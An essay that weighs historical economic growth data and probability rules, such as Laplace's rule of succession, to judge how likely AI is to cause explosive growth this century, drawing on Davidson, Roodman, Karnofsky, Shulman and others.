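Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too poor to use. But he pointed out that discarding them also removes evidence against smooth acceleration, since growth in that period was slower than the theory predicts. The data since 1500 are better, and growth clearly rose over several of those centuries. He also considered one accelerating curve a simpler explanation than several eras that each need their own growth rate and starting date.

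Garfinkel replied that a jump lasting a few hundred years would look the same after 1500. Part of the rise in population may also have come from the one-off arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas. He also thought industrial economies differed too much from farming ones for a single equation to describe both. Farming societies got most of their energy from plants and muscles and had almost no organised research.

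Christiano answered that many separate changes would probably have happened at different times and raised growth gradually. But one change may have caused the next. Garfinkel gave the example of the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which trade made English wages unusually high, which gave employers a reason to buy labour-saving machines, and England had cheap coal to run them.

A third possibility is that productivity gains increased in steps. A 2023 version of Philippon's "Additive Growth" found that the yearly gains rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930 and changed little in between. Viewed over three centuries, several such steps would look like a smooth acceleration.

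The existing data can't settle this, though they do show that growth rose enormously after 1500, which both sides accept. Garfinkel considers a smooth but noisy acceleration about as plausible as a jump. Holden Karnofsky has used the long record to argue that this century could be unusually important, but in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* he calls the record's fit with accelerating growth reasonable though ambiguous. Better archaeological evidence could narrow the range, but only if it allowed far more accurate estimates of ancient populations than anyone can make now.

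### Has growth already peaked?

Magnus Vinding's objection concerns the most reliable part of the historical data. His paper *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* compares growth rates each time the world economy doubled. If larger economies grow faster, the rate should rise with each doubling. It did for most of recorded history, but growth peaked at 5 to 6 percent a year in the 1960s and is now closer to 3 percent, even though the economy has doubled about three times since. Vinding considers a slowdown on this scale unprecedented.

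De Long's figures contain one earlier slowdown, when the time output took to double rose from about 820 years before AD 1 to about 1,040 years after. But growth recovered during the next doubling, and the ancient figures are unreliable. Vinding is right that the recent slowdown has lasted through more doublings, and this slowdown is strong evidence against any forecast that simply extends the old curve, including the one for 2047.

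Roodman replies to this kind of evidence that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of invention, so the present one could be a pause lasting a century. That is possible, but the same argument could be made about almost any period of slow growth. The demographic transition is a better explanation because researchers can check it separately. World growth has fallen by about two percentage points since the 1960s and population growth by about one, so slower population growth directly accounts for roughly half of the decline. The end of postwar rebuilding and of the fastest catch-up in Europe and Japan probably explains much of the rest.

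But takeoff modelers who give this answer can no longer say that the world is still on an accelerating path. If growth accelerated because higher output led to more people, the acceleration ended when that stopped happening, and economic growth should keep slowing as population growth slows. The long record then supports explosive growth only if something makes the workforce grow with output again, such as AI workers whose numbers rise with output as human numbers once did.

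## Which period of history should forecasts about AI start from?

The last 150 years are the best starting point for forecasts of the next 10 or 15 years. They are a much worse guide to an economy in which machines can do all human work, because no economy in that period had such machines. Most of the dispute is about the decades in between, and about whether economists who start from the last 150 years of steady growth do so for good reasons or out of habit.

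### Three readings of the past

Davidson sorted forecasts for this century into three "stories". The standard story starts from steady frontier growth, which continues at a similar rate until 2100. He uses the label broadly enough to cover both a marked slowdown and a rise to 4 percent a year. The explosive growth story starts from world output since 10,000 BC and extends its acceleration until growth reaches 30 percent a year. In the ignorance story, nobody really understands why growth sped up or why it then became steady, so nobody can rule out another increase in growth.

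Looking only at the data, Davidson would give some weight to both trends. He favours the standard story for the near future because its data are more recent and more accurate. He gives the explosive story more weight over longer periods because it draws on a longer record.

The starting date has a large effect on the forecast. Davidson fitted Roodman's accelerating model to shorter and shorter parts of the world output series. When the data began in 1300 or earlier, the model put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 50 percent. With data from 1600 or 1800 onward, it still predicted explosive growth, but later. A model of this kind predicts an eventual explosion from any series in which growth rose on average, but US income growth has hardly risen since 1870. The forecast also depends on today's growth rate. Accelerating models typically imply that the world economy should already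 be growing by about 7 percent a year. When Davidson started his own version from the actual rate of about 3.5 percent, explosive growth came roughly 40 years later.

### Do economists choose the steady record by default?

Davidson found a survey in which every expert was at least 90 percent confident that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year, on average, until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1 percent. But the organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent American growth. They did not mention the acceleration in growth before 1900 or advanced AI, or ask about explosive growth. The survey shows what experts forecast when given the twentieth century as a reference class, so it is weak evidence that the twentieth century is the right one to use.

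Davidson also disputes the argument that 30 percent growth is too far outside the past range. The same argument could have been used to wrongly rule out 0.3 percent growth in 5000 BC and 3 percent growth in 1750. However, it would have been right in most centuries, since growth set new records mainly after 1400. Davidson concedes that a tenfold rise in the growth rate by 2100 would be faster than any earlier one. But the last tenfold rise was also far faster than the one before it, so he does not think the past sets a minimum time for the next.

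Carl Shulman, who thinks economists misapply habits from steady-growth models, makes a similar point about quantities. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he notes that about 10 million early humans once had little more than stone axes. Today's 8 billion people produce thousands of times as much of almost everything. This is a good answer to anyone who finds a thousandfold increase absurd in itself, but it doesn't show that one could happen within a few decades.

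### The burden of proof

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) argued that predicting world-changing AI within a few decades is less extraordinary than it sounds. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, which had published the Davidson report he relied on, so the two sources are not independent.

Karnofsky treats the reaction "that's too wild" as a rough prior. If a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, listeners think of all the start-ups that failed to become Google. She can still persuade them, but she has to explain what makes hers different. Similarly, because growth has been steady, anyone who predicts explosive growth has to explain why the pattern would change.

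Karnofsky accepts that burden for early dates, calling the steady-growth view reasonable and saying it makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. He thinks the burden is lighter over longer periods, because growth has sped up over most of economic history and the last 200 years could be a "blip". How much lighter it is depends on how people turn history into a probability.

### What a simple counting rule implies

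The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event using only how often it has happened. If it has happened in S of T trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (S + 1) / (T + 2).

The rule runs into trouble when nobody can say what a trial is. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, showed that it gives different answers depending on how people divide up time. If 150 years without a break in growth count as two trials of 75 years, the chance of a break in the next 75 is 25 percent. If they count as 150 trials of one year, it is 33 percent. Sevilla and Erdil's version removes the problem by treating time as continuous:

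chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 + t/T)^−(S+1)

T is now the length of the record, and t is the length of the forecast period. The extra 1 in the exponent acts like an imaginary event, so the chance of something that has never happened stays above zero. If the forecaster starts the record at the first event, the exponent is S instead, because the record was bound to include that event.

For steady frontier growth, S is 0, T is 150 and t is 75. The chance of a break, meaning any lasting change in the growth rate, up or down, is therefore 1 − 1/1.5, or one in three. If upward and downward breaks are equally likely, the chance of an upward break is one in six, and most upward breaks would presumably leave growth far below 30 percent.

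The longer record has two large upward breaks, farming and industry, in about 12,000 years. The rule puts the chance of another in the next 75 years at 1.2 percent if farming is treated as the start of the record, and 1.9 percent if it is counted as a break. So a forecaster who looks only at the steady period should think a break more likely than a forecaster who considers all of history. This is because 150 years are too few to tell whether breaks come every 200 years or every 5,000, while the long record shows that thousands of years can pass without one.

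Measuring history in doublings of output instead of years changes the result again. In De Long's series, world output has doubled about 16 times since 10,000 BC. If it keeps growing by 3 percent a year, it will double another 3.2 times in the next 75 years.

| Record | Unit of time | Breaks so far | Chance of another within 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier growth, last 150 years | Years | 0 | 33%, up or down |
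| World output, last 12,000 years | Years | 2 | 1.2–1.9% |
| World output, last 12,000 years | Doublings of output | 2 | 31–42% |

The last two rows apply the same formula to the same history and the same two breaks, but one counts by years and the other by doublings. Counting by years assumes that a year in 8000 BC, when a few million people were alive, was as likely to produce a break as a year with 8 billion, which is hard to believe if breaks come from people inventing things. Counting by doublings assumes that each doubling brings the same chance of a break, whether it takes 10,000 years or 20. This fits better with the idea that breaks come from invention, but two breaks are too few to test it.

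These differences determine how heavy Karnofsky's burden of proof is. Raising the probability of a break from 1.2 percent to 50 percent requires evidence about 80 times as likely to appear if a break is coming as if it isn't. Starting from one in six, the evidence needs to be only five times as likely, and from 31 percent, a little over twice as likely.

If eras of growth have a typical length, Hanson's figures suggest that a break is nearly due. Output doubled almost nine times in the hunting era and about seven and a half times in the farming era. It has doubled about five times since 1903, when industry became the largest part of his model economy. At 3 percent growth, the industrial era would match the earlier two in number of doublings in roughly 50 to 80 years. But two completed eras can't establish a typical length, and the short era that Hanson found between farming and industry lasted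 only three doublings. Under Sevilla and Erdil's rule, which doesn't assume a typical length, an event looks less likely the longer it has failed to happen.

### Why one in three is probably too high

According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because it gives them a 50 percent chance in the first period. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version has the same problem when the record is still short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

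Forecasts of AI itself show how large the error can be. By 2021, researchers had been trying to build human-level AI for about 65 years, counting from 1956. The simple rule would have given them a 55 percent chance of succeeding by 2100. An earlier report by Davidson, whose results Karnofsky summarises, extended this kind of reasoning with more careful starting assumptions. Its best guess was 20 percent, with a range from 5 to 35 percent.

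The same correction works for growth. Suppose that before looking at any data, a forecaster thinks a pattern of steady growth has an even chance of lasting m years. After T years without a break, the chance of one in the next t years is

t / (m + T + t)

| Even chance of lasting | Chance of a break in 15 years | Chance of a break in 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| No initial view (m = 0) | 9% | 33% |
| 300 years | 3% | 14% |
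| 1,000 years | 1% | 6% |

The figure of one in three therefore comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption. Economists who start by expecting steady growth to last for centuries can use the same 150-year record and arrive at 6 percent. They would have to explain why they expected that before seeing the record.

### The chance of a new bottleneck

Erdil and Besiroglu instead used the counting rule to estimate the chance that, if AI restarts the acceleration of growth, a new bottleneck stops it before growth has risen tenfold.

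They measured history by acceleration. Since the agricultural era, world growth had risen by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30-fold, when population growth stopped keeping up with output. That is one bottleneck in 1.5 tenfold accelerations. Reaching 30 percent growth from today's 3 percent requires one more:

1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 0.40

The result is a 40 percent chance of failure, assuming that acceleration starts at all. This estimate can't be precise because it rests on a single past bottleneck, and it changes considerably with the assumptions. In De Long's series, the growth rate rose by about 2.6 orders of magnitude from its level after 10,000 BC to the present, and using that figure instead of 1.5 lowers the estimate to 28 percent. Keeping 1.5 but adding the imaginary event from Sevilla and Erdil's formula raises it to 64 percent.

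Erdil and Besiroglu call 40 percent naive and put their own estimate much lower, because they think the combined returns to labour and capital are well above what acceleration requires. They also argue that a rapid build-up of AI workers could push growth past 30 percent for a time even if a bottleneck appeared later. Both reasons come from growth theory, so someone who distrusts the theory has no reason to go below 40 percent.

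### The case for starting with the last 150 years

Economists know far more about growth since 1870 than about growth before 1500. The early figures rest largely on guesses about population, and a different guess can remove the acceleration in growth. Still, having accurate data about a period doesn't mean the next century will resemble it.

A better reason to start from the last 150 years is that AI is arriving in a similar economy, with large companies, organised research, building permits, clinical trials and voters who object to sudden change. All of these affect how fast a new technology raises output, and farming societies had few of them. The recent record includes their combined effect on electricity, cars and computers, which would be missing from even the best data on ancient Mesopotamia.

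Steady growth has also continued despite many predictions that it would end. In 1938 the economist Alvin Hansen warned that slower population growth and a shortage of new industries could leave the United States stagnating, but a long boom followed World War II. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In both cases, extending the past trend in American incomes would have given a good forecast.

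Karnofsky thinks people exaggerate the history of failed AI predictions. He cites an Open Philanthropy review which found that excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs built for narrow commercial uses. On this account, there had been only one wave of premature predictions by 2021, far fewer than sceptics suggest. That wave is still a reason to doubt people in the field when they give confident dates, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen to growth if the machines Simon described did arrive.

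Even researchers who model a growth takeoff accept steady past growth as a guide to the effects of most inventions. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that a new technology chosen at random is very unlikely to cause explosive growth, and they would apply that low prior to cheap fusion power. They make an exception for AI that can do most or all human work.

### Choosing precedents by mechanism

Their exception relies on choosing precedents from periods in which growth had the same causes, regardless of when those periods occurred. Fusion would make energy cheaper, but labour would be as scarce as before. If growth stayed steady because labour could not be accumulated, the past record is weak evidence about an economy in which it can be.

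*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) explains that the rule of succession assumes the experiment stays the same from one trial to the next. A hundred tosses of one coin are no guide to a coin with a different weight. If AI turned labour into something factories could make, 150 years of steady growth would likewise be no guide to what followed. But the same assumption also limits how much we can learn from the distant past, because a village that turned extra grain into more children differs from a factory that builds AI workers.

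Shulman uses the mechanism to explain why computers are a poor precedent. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says that doubling a country's workforce roughly doubles its output once capital has had time to adjust. But doubling the world's computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. He thinks this is because computers did only a small share of the economy's tasks. If AI could replace workers broadly, he would expect each doubling of computing power to at least double revenue.

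Davidson says that forecasting explosive growth from AI does partly amount to claiming that "this time is different", because the returns to AI research would have to be much larger than the returns to research over the last century. But he also says AI would restore an older pattern in which more output led to more workers.

Choosing the historical period by mechanism splits a forecast into two cases. Davidson gave at least a 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to affect growth this century, and at least a one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Multiplying the two gives at least a 10 percent chance of explosive growth, and his overall estimate was about 30 percent. If AI does not reach that level, he expects growth to slow as population growth slows. A forecaster can therefore use recent history for a future in which people remain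 essential, but it provides little evidence about a future in which they don't.

### Problems with choosing by mechanism

Nobody is certain why growth became steady. Davidson considered the possibility that research became much harder in the twentieth century, in which case adding more workers might not make growth accelerate again. He concluded that falling birth rates were the more important cause, because in several growth models they would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had stayed easier to find. His evidence comes from models, and we can't check it against a twentieth century in which birth rates stayed high.

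Uncertainty about the labour explanation should lower the estimated chance of explosive growth, but not to zero. Suppose someone assumes that AI can do all human work, and gives explosive growth a 50 percent chance if the explanation is right and 5 percent if it is wrong. The overall chance is then 39 percent if they are 75 percent confident in the explanation, and 23 percent if they are 40 percent confident.

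In the farming era, extra output produced extra people for thousands of years, yet world growth did not reach even 0.3 percent a year until 1400 at the earliest. A workforce that grows with output was clearly not enough for fast growth. Modelers who predict a takeoff can reply that children take many years to grow up and that land was scarce, while factories could turn out AI workers quickly. This is a good reply, but it makes their forecast depend on how quickly people can build AI workers and what else runs short, and we can't learn either from the long historical record.

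The full replacement of human labour also has no precedent. The closest is population growth, but new people consume as well as produce, so a country can double its population and its output without making anyone richer. AI workers presumably would not consume, so the extra output would have to go to the people already there. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this may be harder, especially if AI does little to speed up research. They reply that giving everyone in a country the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without new technology, provided there were enough resources. That would give AI workers plenty to do, but no economy has ever raised its people's living standards by 30 percent a year.

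Anyone can also invent a mechanism after choosing a conclusion. An enthusiast in 1999 could have said that the old growth rates no longer applied because the internet, unlike earlier technologies, let people copy information at almost no cost. A mechanism deserves more trust if someone proposed it for another purpose and it explains facts it wasn't designed to explain. The labour mechanism does fairly well by this standard. In 1956, Solow assumed that capital can't produce labour when he was trying to explain ordinary growth. Kremer's theory that larger populations produce more ideas also fits the development of regions that had lost contact with one another.

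Starting in 1870 is also a choice made in hindsight, by people who know how steady American growth looks from that date. World output since 1700 shows a large acceleration, and American productivity since 1950 shows a slowdown. 1870 is better justified than most starting dates because it is roughly when modern research and industry took hold, but that justification is already an argument about what causes growth.

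### Which evidence should change people's minds?

Another five years of steady growth should hardly change anyone's view. Under the simple counting rule, they would lower the chance of a break in the following 75 years from 33.3 to 32.6 percent. A takeoff modeler who expects AI to replace workers in the 2050s would also have predicted steady growth for those five years.

Shulman's fraction matters to people who start from the record of steady growth. If each doubling of computing power began to bring half a doubling of revenue, and kept doing so for years, computers would be taking over a much larger share of the economy's work. The revenue would have to come from customers who use the computing to produce things, because an investment boom can raise chip sales for a few years before anyone knows whether the chips are useful.

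Fast growth in one part of the economy could be another early sign. Davidson notes that manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution noticeably affected total output. In 2021 he doubted that explosive growth would come within two decades because he saw no comparable industry, though he did not know how early such a sign should appear. Many small industries grow by 30 percent a year for a while, so the ones to watch are those that could come to make up most of the economy, such as robots, chips and power generation. If they began to pass Nordhaus's spending test, that would be strong evidence against the view that AI will affect growth as computers did.

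For people who start from the long record, the most important evidence would be slow growth despite highly capable AI. Suppose AI systems and robots could do nearly every job without supervision, and ten years later the world economy was still growing by less than 5 percent a year. A takeoff modeler might have given that outcome a 20 percent chance, and a sceptic 80 percent. Someone who had been 60 percent confident in the takeoff view should then lower that to about 27 percent. If growth had instead passed 15 percent, sceptics would have to change their view even more, because they had considered such growth very unlikely.
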